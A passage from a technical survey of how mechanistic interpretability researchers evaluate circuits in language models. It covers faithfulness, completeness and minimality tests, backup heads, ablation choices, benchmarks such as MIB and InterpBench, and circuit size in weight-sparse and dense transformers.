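Completeness is harder to establish because the circuit's 26 heads have about 67 million subsets. Wang and colleagues tried random subsets, whole classes of heads such as the name movers, and subsets from a greedy search that added one head at a time to maximize the gap. The first two kinds gave only small gaps. The greedy search found gaps up to 3.09, or 87% of the model's logit difference, so the circuit fails the strictest version of the test. The sets it found mixed heads from several classes, and the researchers could not interpret most of them.

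For minimality, they found a suitable K for every head, but they required only a small effect. Some heads changed the logit difference by little more than 1% of its original value.

A simpler circuit shows why faithfulness is not enough. It leaves out several heads, including those that lower the correct name's logit and those that act as backups. Its logit difference is within 0.1 of the model's, which is closer than the full 26-head circuit gets. But when the researchers removed random subsets or whole classes of heads from both the model and this circuit, the model did much better.

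Backup heads explain much of the gap. When Wang and colleagues removed all three name movers, the model's logit difference fell by only 5%, because other heads took over the copying. They suggest that dropout may have caused this, since it trains a network to work with some of its parts missing.

### Two meanings of completeness

Suppose a network has two heads, A and B, either of which is enough for a logit difference of 3. With both removed, the difference is 0. A circuit with only A is perfectly faithful, but it fails the completeness test, because removing A lowers the circuit's difference to 0 while the full network's stays at 3.

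| Circuit | Heads removed (K) | Circuit without K | Network without K | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | None | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| A | A | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| A and B | A | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| A and B | A and B | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The circuit with both heads is complete. It is also minimal, although removing A alone changes nothing. The minimality test allows removing B first, and removing A then makes a difference of 3.

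Many later studies use "completeness" for a simpler test in which they remove the whole circuit and measure what the rest of the network can still do. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, define it as

completeness = (m(M∖C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

Here m is the average logit difference and ∅ is the network with every part ablated. The ideal completeness is 0. Faithfulness uses the same formula with m(C) in place of m(M∖C), and its ideal value is 1. In the two-head example, the circuit with only A has a completeness of 3/3 = 1 because removing A doesn't change the logit difference. The circuit with both heads has a completeness of 0.

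Apart from the scaling, this is Wang's test with K set to the whole circuit. It can miss a backup that depends on the circuit. Suppose head S marks the name to avoid, head N copies the other name, and head B does N's job when N is missing. Both N and B need the signal from S. If the circuit consists of S and N, removing it also disables B, so the completeness score is 0, the ideal value. Removing only N makes the circuit fail, but the full network still works because B replaces N, so Wang's test gives a large gap. The backups in GPT-2 small are much like B.

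Papers also differ on whether a high or low completeness score is good. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, measure how far the network's output moves when they remove the circuit. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) reports a completeness of 0.998 for circuits whose removal cuts accuracy to 0.44%, so a value near 1 is apparently good in that paper.

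| Source | What completeness compares | Ideal |
|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Circuit and network after losing the same heads, for every subset | Gap of 0 |
| Arora and colleagues | Network without the circuit and fully ablated network, as a share | 0 |
| Chen and colleagues | Network without the circuit and full network | As different as possible |
| *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* | Apparently the performance lost without the circuit | Apparently 1 |

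Good scores on the removal test are common. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, removing the circuit reduced accuracy to exactly 0% for 69 of 75 circuits in the Pythia models. Arora and colleagues found circuits for subject-verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B that had about 200 neurons and came close to the ideal on both of their measures. But a low score after removal is weak evidence on its own, because removing any part that the whole model depends on would also destroy performance.

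The modular addition network does well on both halves of the test, since the ten key directions in its MLP's output perform well alone and the rest of the network fails without them. Wang's full test is also feasible on this network, because its five key frequencies have only 32 subsets.

### AND, OR and ADDER gates

Chen and colleagues generalise the two-head example by treating a circuit as a set of gates, each with several parts that send signals to the same receiver. In an AND gate, the receiver needs all the signals. In an OR gate, any one is enough. In an ADDER gate, the signals' separate contributions add up.

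The direction of the ablation determines which of these a researcher finds. Noising starts from a normal run and replaces one signal at a time with its value from a run on a corrupted input, such as the same sentence with a different name. Denoising starts from the corrupted run and restores one signal at a time to its normal value. The table shows the receiver's value for a gate with two inputs, each equal to 1 in the normal run and 0 in the corrupted one.

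| Gate | Noising one input | Denoising one input |
|---|---|---|
| AND | 1 → 0 | 0 → 0 |
| OR | 1 → 1 | 0 → 1 |
| ADDER | 2 → 1 | 0 → 1 |

When inputs are tested one at a time, noising has no effect on an OR gate and denoising has no effect on an AND gate. Most methods for finding circuits use noising, so they tend to miss redundancy. A method that permanently drops each unneeded input before testing the next will drop the first input of an OR gate and keep the second, so the circuit it finds depends on the order of testing. Methods that use gradients to estimate each input's effect separately will drop both inputs.

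Faithfulness and completeness also require different circuits. The smallest faithful circuit needs every input of the AND and ADDER gates but only one input of each OR gate. The smallest circuit that passes the removal test needs every input of the OR and ADDER gates but only one input of each AND gate, since removing one input disables the gate. A circuit chosen to be small and faithful will therefore usually be incomplete if the network has any redundancy.

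Chen and colleagues propose using both noising and denoising. They label connections that only noising finds as AND, those that only denoising finds as OR, and those that both find as ADDER. They added this to three existing search methods and tested it on GPT-2 small with three tasks, including the indirect-object task. At equal sizes, from 100 to 5,000 connections, removing the combined circuits did more damage than removing the noising circuits, while faithfulness was about the same. The combined circuits also varied less between random starts. For one search method, on the indirect-object task with 1,000 connections, two noising circuits differed in about 90 more connections, on average, than two combined circuits.

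In the indirect-object circuit, the inputs to an OR gate nearly always came from heads with the same role, as one would expect of backups. AND gates typically joined heads with different roles.

The gate labels are uncertain because they depend on how the search is run. If the noising search returns many more connections than the denoising search, some ADDER inputs are mislabeled as AND. Chen and colleagues avoid this by giving both searches the same number of connections, but this is an assumption about the network. One search method also found nearly equal numbers of all three gates, while another found mostly ADDER connections.

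The type of gate can depend on how performance is measured. In Rangamani's recurrent network for modular addition, deleting any one of the six frequencies barely lowered accuracy, so by that measure the frequencies seem redundant and resemble an OR gate. But the network's logits are sums of waves, so each deletion should change the correct answer's margin over the others, which makes the frequencies an ADDER gate when performance is measured by logits.

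### Looking for the backups

Backups are hard to find because they do little until something else fails. In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) measure the effect of ablating each head, first in the normal model and then after removing a chosen set of main heads, and rank the heads by how much the effect grows. Heads that never matter, or that matter equally in both cases, show no growth.

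In one test on GPT-2 small, removing the three name movers lowered the logit difference, initially 2.57 on the prompts tested, by only 0.28. Removing the eight known backup heads as well lowered it by 1.9 times the sum of the heads' separate effects.

Gong and colleagues' ranking placed a known backup above a randomly chosen other head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best method that looked only at the intact model. With only eight backups among 141 candidates, the top of the list still contained false alarms. The ranking did no better than chance when they instead removed other sets of three heads whose removal did similar damage. Adding the heads it found to an incomplete circuit reduced their measure of incompleteness by about half, from 0.47 to 0.24.

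With this method, a researcher must first name the main heads. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) instead removes an entire circuit and repeats the search on what is left. In four models with up to 4 billion parameters, each original circuit had a faithfulness of at least 0.85, but none of the replacements exceeded 0.0005. According to the study, this search could miss a backup spread over many connections. It could also miss one that shares some of its early steps with the removed circuit, like head B in the earlier example.

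In larger models, redundancy can be so widespread that testing single heads reveals little. Gao and Gao (2026), in *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*, studied how models with 3 to 4 billion parameters learn arbitrary labels from examples in a prompt. About twenty heads record which kind of sentence each label followed. Together the top twenty carry 64% to 92% of the effect, but none carries more than 5%, and removing six of them did no more damage than removing six random heads from the same layers. A minimality test on single heads would reject most of this group, even though the group carries most of the effect.

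### How much depends on the ablation

*Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) lists six choices that define an ablation. No two of the seven earlier studies it compares made all six choices the same way.

| Choice | Options |
|---|---|
| Size of the parts | Layers, heads, neurons or learned features |
| Kind of part | Nodes, single connections between them, or whole paths from input to output |
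| Replacement value | Zero, an average, noise, or the value from another input |
| Token positions | All positions, or only those the circuit specifies |
| Direction | Destroy the signal in a normal run, or restore it in a corrupted run |
| What to replace | The circuit, or everything else |

They then varied these choices for the indirect-object circuit. Wang and colleagues had described it as a set of connections between heads but tested it by ablating whole heads, which gave the 87% figure. Ablating connections at the specified token positions matches the description better, but gave a median score well over 100%. Using values from another sentence instead of averages lowered the scores, as did ablating at every token position.

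The score also depends on whether we average over prompts before or after dividing the circuit's logit difference by the model's. Suppose the model has logit differences of 4 and 0.5 on two prompts, and the circuit has 2 and 1. Averaging first gives 1.5/2.25 = 67%. Dividing first gives 50% and 200%, which average 125%. Wang and colleagues averaged first, which gives substantially lower scores on their circuit than dividing first.

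Averages also hide a wide spread between prompts. A few prompts scored tens of thousands of percent, which can happen when the full model's logit difference is close to zero. Even the middle half of the scores covered a wide range. Miller and colleagues conclude that the circuit matches the model on average but not on many individual sentences.

Some of the spread is systematic, since sentences that name the indirect object second ("John and Mary", then "John gave") scored higher than those that name it first. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) found the same pattern with an automatic search on GPT-2. A circuit found on sentences that name the indirect object first had a faithfulness of −0.12 on sentences with that order and 0.20 on sentences with the opposite order.

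The choice of replacement values can change what an ablation test measures. One example is a circuit for recalling which of three sports an athlete plays. When Miller and colleagues replaced all activations with averages, accuracy was roughly 33%, the same as guessing. When they used values from a prompt about an athlete in a different sport, accuracy fell to 0%, because those values favor a wrong answer as well as removing the right one.

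Miller and colleagues write that "the ablation partly determines the task." If the circuit should include whatever makes GPT-2 output a name at all, ablated activations should be replaced with zero. If it should only explain the choice between names, an average is better, because it preserves the information that a name comes next. Even a tiny network compiled from a known program had two different correct circuits, one for each kind of replacement. A faithfulness score reported without its ablation method therefore leaves the task that the circuit is meant to explain partly undefined.

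### What benchmarks now measure

The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (*MIB*; Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) standardises many of these choices so that researchers can compare methods for finding circuits. It provides a fixed corrupted input for each example and uses the same normalised faithfulness formula as Arora and colleagues. Each method has to produce circuits of ten sizes, from 0.1% to 100% of the model's connections, and two scores summarise the curve of faithfulness against size.

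The circuit performance ratio (CPR) is the area under this curve, and higher is better. The circuit-model distance (CMD) is the area between the curve and 1, and 0 is best. A circuit scores well on CPR if it performs the task well, and on CMD if it behaves like the model, including its mistakes.

Random circuits have a CMD of about 0.75. A method gets this score if its circuits all fail until they contain the whole model, because the gap is then 1 up to a size of 50% and falls in a straight line to 0 at 100%, which gives an area of 0.5 + 0.25. On Llama 3.1 8B, the best methods scored 0.01 on the indirect-object task, 0.00 on arithmetic and 0.18 on the harder of two sets of school science questions.

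A method can score near zero even if its very small circuits fail, because those circuits account for little of the area. For example, if a method's circuits failed completely with up to 1% of the connections and worked perfectly with 2% or more, its CMD would be only 0.015.

The benchmark also provides indirect evidence of interactions between parts. On the indirect-object task, measuring the exact effect of ablating each connection worked slightly better than estimating it from gradients on GPT-2, with a CMD of 0.02. On Qwen 2.5 it did much worse, scoring 0.49 against 0.01 to 0.02 for the best estimates, even though exact measurements should be more accurate. Mueller and colleagues suggest this may be because they used fewer examples for the exact method, which is slower, and because the effects of ablating connections one at a time may not predict the effect of ablating many together.

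A circuit can have a high CPR even if it differs greatly from the model. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports a competition on the benchmark in which the best new method had a CPR of 2.43 on GPT-2's indirect-object task. Averaged over sizes, the method's circuits preferred the right name 2.4 times as strongly as the model does. Leaving out heads that reduce the preference for the right answer can have this effect. Gao and Gao found about two dozen such heads in one of their models. Removing them nearly tripled the model's preference for the right label, but also biased it towards the most recent label.

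CMD penalises such circuits, but *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (2025) points out that it also penalises methods that correctly identify parts with strong negative effects. These methods include those parts in their small circuits, which lowers faithfulness and worsens the CMD score.

Both scores measure only what the circuit does when everything else is ablated, so neither tests completeness in either sense. In the two-head example, a method that found only A could get a perfect CMD.

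### Ablating in the worst combination

Miller and colleagues recommend checking the worst case as well as the average. Bushnaq and colleagues do this for the small language model they split into subcomponents. They use an optimiser to search for the most harmful way to wholly or partly remove the subcomponents marked as unimportant, while leaving the important ones in place.

They measure the damage by the KL divergence. This is the average extra surprise, in nats, of someone who expects the text to follow the ablated model's predictions when it follows the original model's.

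| Optimisation steps | KL divergence |
|---|---|
| 20 | 0.83 |
| 40 | 1.35 |
| 80 | 3.84 |
| 160 | 25.3 |
| 320 | 40.2 |

A uniform guess over the model's vocabulary would give a divergence of at most 10.83. After 160 steps, the ablated model is therefore much worse than a uniform guess, although the optimiser has removed only parts marked as unimportant. With 20 steps, the model's text still makes some sense.

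One reason to test combinations is that errors can cancel. Suppose one part raises a logit by 5 and another lowers it by 5. Removing both leaves the logit unchanged, so a description that omits both would pass a test that removes all the unimportant parts together. Removing only one shifts the logit by 5, so Bushnaq and colleagues would count both as important.

Their test does not detect redundancy, though. If either of two parts is enough to produce the output, the method can mark one as important and the other as unimportant. The optimiser is only allowed to remove the unimportant one, so the output stays the same. Wang's test detects the redundancy because it removes parts of the circuit rather than parts outside it.

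Bushnaq and colleagues want their description to be more robust than it is, but not to survive every possible ablation. A network can hold more mechanisms than it has neurons, and the ones that are idle on a given input then add a little noise to each calculation. This noise mostly cancels, but an optimiser choosing what to ablate can keep the idle mechanisms that push the output one way and remove the rest, so that their small effects add up, as they do in the worst-case bounds of Gross and colleagues. To pass such a test, the description would have to list all the idle mechanisms as important, although the network barely uses them on that input.

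They therefore make the optimiser use the same removals at every token of all 128 texts in a batch. Noise differs from one text to the next, so the optimiser can't exploit it everywhere with a single set of removals and has to find a flaw that affects many texts. The figures in the table already reflect this restriction, which suggests that much of the damage comes from real flaws in the decomposition.

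It is still an open question how much robustness is enough. Bushnaq and colleagues suggest setting the standard by the ablations people would realistically make. For example, someone who wants to delete a model's knowledge of biology would remove the parts that matter on biology texts and need the model to behave as before on everything else. These removals are very unlikely to line up with the noise on other texts, so a description could be reliable enough for this edit and still fail when an optimiser chooses the ablations.

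## How many parts a circuit needs at equal performance

A circuit that keeps 87% of a model's performance with 26 heads is hard to rank against one that keeps 95% with 60, because it is smaller but fits less well. Researchers can avoid this trade-off by fixing the performance that a circuit has to reach:

size(τ) = the smallest number of parts in any circuit whose loss is at most τ

A circuit's parts can be nodes, such as neurons or attention heads, or the edges that connect them. Researchers can count these parts without knowing what algorithm the circuit implements, so they can compare two pretrained models on any task that both perform.

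The number of parts a circuit needs depends on the performance target. Rangamani's recurrent network, for example, kept 100% accuracy with four of its six frequencies and 87.3% with three. It therefore needs at most four frequencies to reach 99% accuracy and at most three to reach 85%.

Equally accurate networks can have circuits of different sizes. *The price of knowing how a network computes* (2026) defines circuit size as the smallest number of components whose success rate at carrying a task variable exceeds a threshold. With a threshold of 0.9, of thirty recurrent networks with 100% accuracy, ten had a circuit size of 2, nineteen had 3 and one had 4.

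Finding the smallest circuit is usually infeasible. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) drops the requirement that a circuit be minimal because the search is computationally intractable. Reported sizes are therefore normally upper bounds on the minimum, and a search may guarantee only something weaker than minimality.

*Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) distinguishes several guarantees of minimality. Suppose head A gives the right answer alone, heads B and C give it together, and head D adds a disturbance that head E removes. The circuit of A, D and E is locally minimal because removing any one head spoils the answer, although removing both D and E would not. The circuit of B and C is subset-minimal because no head or group of heads can be removed without spoiling the answer, although A alone is smaller. Only A is cardinally minimal, meaning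 that no smaller circuit exists. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) points out that even the smallest circuit may not be unique, since there can be two parts that are each enough alone.

### Transformers with mostly zero weights

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) used circuit size as their main measure of interpretability. They trained GPT-2-style transformers on Python code and, after every training step, set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero. They lowered the number of weights kept over the first half of training. In their sparsest models, about 1 weight in 1,000 is nonzero.

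Each node is a single neuron, a single channel inside an attention head, or a single channel that a layer reads from or writes to. An edge is a nonzero weight between two nodes. For example, a neuron, the one channel it reads from, and the one channel it writes to count as three nodes and two edges.

They wrote 20 tasks in which the model must choose between two continuations. In one, a variable starts as either a set or a string, and the model must continue with ".add" or "+=" accordingly. For each task, they trained an on/off switch for every node to minimise a combination of task loss and circuit size. Switched-off nodes were fixed at their average activation over the pretraining data. The target loss was 0.15, or a probability of about 86% on the right answer. An even guess between two answers has a loss of 0.69.

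The average circuit size is the geometric mean of the edge counts, which keeps one large circuit from dominating. For two circuits of 10 and 1,000 edges, the geometric mean is 100 and the ordinary mean is 505. Circuits in a sparse model were about 16 times smaller than those in a dense model with the same pretraining loss, and the ratio was similar at other target losses. Ablating only the circuit's nodes in the sparse model severely damaged performance.

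Some of this difference could come from counting edges. If a circuit keeps 20 channels and 20 neurons that read from them, a dense model has 400 edges between them, whereas a sparse model might have 40. A replication described below avoids this problem by counting nodes.

### Closing a string

The clearest example is the circuit that closes a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. It has 12 nodes and 9 edges.

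1. In the first MLP layer, one neuron detects an opening quotation mark of either kind. Another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one.
2. A later attention head uses the detector to decide where to look, so the last token attends to the opening mark.
3. The head copies the value of the other neuron to the last token. A positive value favours a double mark and a negative value a single one.

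The two neurons and the two attention channels have 41 edges to the rest of the network, and the circuit uses 9 of them. Gao and colleagues took this as a hopeful sign that someone could find such a circuit by following the edges, without task data.

A second circuit determines whether the model closes a list with one bracket or two. It averages an "open bracket" signal over the preceding tokens and compares the result with a threshold. Two open brackets give an average of 0.2 over 10 tokens but 0.02 over 100, so the model should treat a long nested list as flat and close it with one bracket. The model does make this error, and so do dense models of similar ability. A correct prediction about new inputs is better evidence for an explanation of a circuit than the circuit's size is.

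The diagram of this circuit has only seven nodes and four edges, but the researchers removed redundant parts by hand and rescaled others to compensate. Their automatic search can't do this, and it also tends to keep a few nodes that hardly matter.

### The price of sparsity

Making a model sparser while keeping its total number of weights fixed shrinks its circuits but raises its pretraining loss. Widening the model while keeping the number of nonzero weights fixed gives smaller circuits and a lower loss. Training for longer also lowers the loss but generally enlarges the circuits, much as the Pythia models became harder to compress during training.

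Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much compute as dense models of similar ability, partly because today's chips are built to multiply dense blocks of numbers. Gao and colleagues could not scale past tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping the circuits interpretable. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey published a year later, still lists this as a challenge.

They also caution that circuit size is only a proxy for interpretability. To check that people could understand the circuits, they spent about one researcher-day on each of three circuits, chosen because they seemed simple. Many nodes, especially in circuits for harder tasks, still took part in several unrelated computations.

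### Small circuits that the model does not use

*Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful* (Drori, 2026) repeated the experiment with two-layer models trained on simple English stories, counting nodes instead of edges. Sparse models had smaller circuits than a dense model on two of three tasks. On the third, only two of the sparse models had smaller circuits, and the difference was smaller. The sparse models' advantage therefore does not come only from counting edges.

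Drori then tested the search on a nonsense task. In the real task, the model completes "when leo ran to the beach," with "he" and a similar sentence about Mia with "she". In the nonsense version, the right answers are "is" for male names and "when" for female ones. The search found a circuit of about 30 nodes that got over 95% of these right, although the model had no reason to have learned the rule. The real task took about 10 nodes, but without that comparison, someone who saw a small circuit with a low loss would not have known that the task was nonsense.

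Another test used sentences such as "when leo went to the shop, mia urged him". The pronoun refers to the first person, but if the two names always differ in gender, a circuit can also succeed by choosing the pronoun that doesn't match the second name's gender. Drori ran the search 100 times on such sentences, and 77 runs reached the target loss. Many of those circuits used the opposite-gender rule and failed almost completely when both names had the same gender. The full model gave the right pronoun an average probability of 81% on those same-gender sentences, so it can't have been relying on that rule.

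Normalisation explains some of the very small circuits. Suppose 100 nodes each add 0.1 in the direction of the right answer, for a total of 10, and the whole activation has size 20. Normalisation divides by that size, so the signal becomes 10/20 = 0.5. If a circuit keeps five of those nodes and the activation shrinks to size 1, the signal is 0.5/1, which is again 0.5. If the divisor had stayed at 20, the signal would be 0.025. When Drori kept the divisors at their original values, the circuits became much larger. They generalised better in one model and worse in another, so fixing the divisors does not fully solve the problem.

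Drori concludes that the flaw is in the search rather than in sparse training, and advises against judging methods only by circuit size and task loss. Drori had switched from mean ablation to zero ablation because zero ablation gave smaller circuits, but later thought that mean ablation might have been more faithful. Mean ablation would have required about 100 nodes for the pronoun task.

### Testing one weight at a time

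Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, study single weights instead of searching for circuits. They set one weight to zero, find the tokens where the model's predictions change most, and have a language model write short Python rules describing those tokens. A rule may cover no more than half of all tokens. Restoring the weight only where the rule applies must undo at least 75% of the damage, and restoring it only where the rule does not apply may undo at most 25%.

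In the sparse code model, for example, zeroing one weight raised the loss by 0.00042. Restoring the weight only at the words "import" and "from" eliminated this increase, while restoring it everywhere else did not reduce the loss.

The table covers all nonzero weights sampled. Among those with a large effect on the loss, 20% to 30% passed on new text in the sparse models, compared with 0% to 3% in the dense ones. The stricter test in the last column requires the average score across ten separate pieces of new text to pass reliably.

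| Model | Pass on one new text | Pass the stricter test |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse, trained on code | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Sparse, trained on stories | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Dense, trained on stories | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m (dense) | 5.0% | 0.4% |

This supports the claim that sparse training changes the model and not just the outcome of the search. But the test favours sparse models, because a dense model spreads its computation over many more weights, so hardly any weight has a large effect alone. The test also shows when a weight matters but not what it computes, and the Python rules can't express ideas such as "this phrase refers to a person".

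### Counting in different units

Dense pretrained models can also have small circuits if researchers choose suitable parts to count. An MLP first computes each neuron's activation through a separate nonlinearity. A weight matrix then mixes these activations into the MLP's output, which the model adds to its running state.

The coordinates of that output are largely arbitrary. If it carries the signal (1, 0), rotating the coordinates by 45 degrees turns the signal into (0.71, 0.71). The model behaves exactly as before if all the weights that write to or read from the running state rotate too. But the signal now occupies two coordinates instead of one, so the count doubles.

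Neurons can't be rotated in this way. ReLU turns (1, −1) into (1, 0). Rotating (1, −1) by 45 degrees first gives (1.41, 0), which ReLU leaves unchanged, and rotating back gives (1, −1) instead of (1, 0). Coordinates that the architecture singles out like this are called a privileged basis.

Arora and colleagues compared circuits made of neuron activations with circuits made of MLP output coordinates in Llama 3.1 8B. The task was subject-verb agreement, where the model has to continue "The secretaries near the cars" with "have" and not "has". At similar faithfulness and completeness, the neuron activation circuits were about 100 times smaller. The ratio was the same in Gemma 2 2B.

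Sparse autoencoder features still gave somewhat smaller circuits than neurons when the researchers ranked the parts with integrated gradients. This method averages gradients at ten points between two inputs and can be noisy in deep models. The researchers then switched to RelP, which needs only one gradient because it treats attention patterns, normalisation and the neurons' gates as constants for the given input. With RelP, the neuron circuits shrank to the roughly 200 neurons mentioned earlier, close to the autoencoder result.

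The comparison somewhat favors autoencoders, because an autoencoder's error can enter the circuit as a node, which counts as one part however much it contains. The figure of 200 also omits connections. When Arora and colleagues pruned the connections between the top 1,000 neurons, a circuit with over 80% faithfulness had about 100,000 of them.

A privileged basis makes features more likely to line up with neurons, but doesn't guarantee it. In the modular addition network, ten Fourier directions in the MLP's output are enough, although the computation is spread over more than 400 neurons. This smaller count comes from a basis that the architecture does not privilege.

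The better basis can also vary within one language model. Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) studied 13 transcoders in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*. Features that closely match a single neuron account for about half of all feature activity in late layers, but they are much rarer in early layers. Transcoders were also far better than neurons at recognising particular two-word phrases. The feature chosen for a phrase responded to it most strongly in 75.6% of cases, while the chosen neuron almost never did. A task that depends on such phrases might therefore need many neurons but few transcoder features.

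Researchers can also create new units from the weights. *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction* (Yan, Huang and colleagues, 2026) approximates a weight matrix by the product of two sparse matrices. Each unit between the two matrices connects a few inputs to a few outputs. On GPT-2, Qwen2.5 and Qwen3.5-27B, circuits of these units needed fewer edges than circuits of transcoder features to reach the same performance.

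Which of two circuits looks simpler can depend on whether you count nodes or edges. In a matrix with 768 inputs and 3,072 outputs, a unit connected to every input and output has 3,840 edges, so a circuit of three such units has 11,520. A circuit of fifty units with 30 edges each has more nodes but only 1,500 edges.

### What a small circuit is evidence of

A small circuit can come from a clean model, but also from a good basis, a good search method or an easy task. *Circuit Condensation* (Senthil Kumar, 2026) provides the best evidence on search methods, from eight pretrained models and four tasks. The parts are connections between attention heads and MLPs, and each circuit has to stay within 5 percentage points of its full model's accuracy. Dropping connections in random order gave circuits about 13 times as large, on average, as dropping them by EAP-IG, a gradient-based ranking. The models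 and tasks were the same, so the whole difference came from the search.

The effects reported so far are of similar size, although they come from different models and tasks.

| What changed | Effect on circuit size | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Model: dense to weight-sparse | About 16 times fewer edges | Gao and colleagues |
| Units: MLP outputs to neuron activations | About 100 times fewer nodes | Arora and colleagues |
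| Search: random order to EAP-IG | About 13 times fewer edges | Senthil Kumar |
| Ablation: average to zero | Roughly 10 times fewer nodes | Drori |

A small circuit on its own is therefore weak evidence of a clean model. Comparisons between models are more informative if they use the same tasks, units, search and ablation, as Gao and colleagues' comparison did.

Senthil Kumar also retrained the models to make their circuits smaller. The method repeatedly removes the least important connections and trains a small add-on to reproduce the original model's outputs using only the connections that remain. The resulting circuits were on average 8.1 times smaller than the circuits from EAP-IG. So retraining can change the size of a behaviour's circuit even when the model performs the behaviour about as well as before.

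For the indirect-object task, one retrained circuit has 24 heads, while a circuit from the original model with the same accuracy has 61. Earlier work documented the roles of 17 of the 24 heads. Senthil Kumar describes the smaller circuit as part of the published mechanism, not a reconstruction of it. Like other circuits chosen to be small and accurate, it can leave out backup heads.

Circuit size also depends on the task, and nearly all of these tasks are easy. Closing a string requires one bit, whether the opening quotation mark was single or double, and subject-verb agreement also requires one bit. Addition modulo 113, by contrast, has 113 possible answers. Small circuits for one-bit choices do not show that a model's harder abilities have small circuits. Gao and colleagues expect complex behaviour in more capable models to have extremely large circuits.

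Units with the same name are rarely equivalent across pretrained models. At the level of heads and MLPs, GPT-2 small has 2,041 possible connections and Qwen3-4B has 43,993, so a circuit of 400 connections is 20% of the first and 0.9% of the second. A single head or MLP in Qwen3-4B can also do more computation than one in GPT-2 small, which neither the count nor the percentage reflects.

Models can keep the same ranking by circuit size even when the circuits themselves change. Sheng and Fu (2026), in *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, trained transformers to predict steps in simple logical proofs and ranked three training conditions by circuit size. The ranking stayed the same when they repeated the search or split each attention head's inputs into finer parts, but it changed when they raised the permitted loss from 0.04 to 0.08. A comparison at one permitted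 loss may therefore not hold at another.

The most important groups of connections in the circuits of a dense model and a model with 75% of its weights at zero had an overlap of only 0.163, on a scale where 1 means identical. Random selection, weighted by importance, gave 0.155. The overlap between attention heads was 0.028 when ties in their scores were broken at random. It was 0.666 before that correction because many heads had tied scores and the software had listed them in the same order for both models.

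## What the metrics say about random networks and networks with known algorithms

A good measure of cleanness should give a high score to a network whose algorithm is known and a low score to one that has learned nothing. Researchers can build the first kind by compiling a program into a network's weights, and the second by setting the weights randomly.

### Compiling a program into weights

*Tracr* (2023) introduced a compiler of the same name that turns a short program into the weights of a transformer. Programmers write in RASP, a language whose basic operations match what attention heads and MLPs can do. The compiled network runs the program exactly, without training, so researchers can check what an interpretability method finds against the program. *Tracr* also proposes replacing parts of a trained network with compiled parts to measure how well researchers understand the originals,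 much as Nanda and colleagues replaced 433 neurons with formulas.

Knowing the program a network runs is not enough to determine which connections belong to the circuit. Miller and colleagues show this with a compiled network called X-Proportion, which outputs, at each position, the fraction of characters so far that are the letter x. For the input x, a, x, x, it outputs 1, 0.5, 0.67 and 0.75. The network has two layers but uses only the MLP in the first layer and the attention head in the second. The MLP marks every x, and the head averages the marks up to the current position.

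Another connection runs directly from the input to that head. The head uses it only for each token's position, which does not depend on the characters. Replacing the connection's value with its value from another input therefore leaves the output unchanged, so by this test the connection is not part of the circuit. Replacing the value with zero removes the positions and makes the network fail, so the connection has to be included.

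Conmy and colleagues (2023) tested three automatic search methods on X-Proportion and on a compiled network that reverses its input. The methods substituted values from other inputs, or estimated the effect of doing so, but the answer key listed the connections needed under zero ablation, so all three seemed to make mistakes. Miller and colleagues changed the answer key to match the ablation, adapted two of the methods to work on connections instead of nodes, and found that all three recovered the circuits perfectly. Either key can be right, depending on whether working out positions counts as part of the task.

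### Known circuits in trained weights

Compiled networks also differ greatly from trained ones. Most of their weights and activations are zero, and they never store several features in overlapping directions, which trained networks often do. A method could do well on compiled networks by exploiting these differences.

Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024), in *InterpBench*, therefore trained 86 small transformers to follow known circuits. Of these circuits, 85 came from compiled programs and one from a simplified version of the indirect-object circuit. They assigned each part of the compiled network to a part of a new network with spare attention heads. During training, they ran both networks on one input, swapped in a part's value from another input, and penalised the new network if its output differed from the compiled network's.

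This penalty is not enough by itself because it never tests the spare parts. If one spare part adds *x* to the output and another subtracts *x*, they cancel and the network passes, although changing either one alone would change the output. Gupta and colleagues added a second penalty for any change in the output when they swapped a spare part's value. They evaluated 16 of the program-based networks in detail and trained each until it passed both kinds of swap on every validation example.

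The extra realism changed the ranking of search methods. ACDC, which tests connections one at a time, clearly beat subnetwork probing, whereas an earlier comparison on a few tasks had found them about equal. Some of this gap may come from the benchmark. Subnetwork probing relies on gradients, and Gupta and colleagues noticed that gradients in their networks were very small, perhaps because the networks were trained to perfect scores.

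The results here also depend on the choice of ablation. When the researchers replaced activations with their averages, only the parts in the known circuit had an effect. When they used zeros instead, some spare parts also had an effect, because training allows a spare part to contribute a constant.

For one program, Gupta and colleagues compared the weights of the compiled network, their own network, and a network trained in the ordinary way. In the matrix they examined, their network's weights were distributed much like the ordinary network's and very unlike the compiled network's. A measure based only on weights could therefore give very different scores to two networks that implement the same known circuit. The benchmark provides little evidence about language models, because each of its networks is tiny and does only one task. Gupta and colleagues treat it as a minimum standard, since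 a method that fails on it is unlikely to work on a large model.

### From compiled circuits to GPT-2

Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, applied the same three tests to compiled, toy and pretrained networks.

- Equivalence: the circuit and the full network should each do better than the other on about half the inputs, give or take 10 percentage points.
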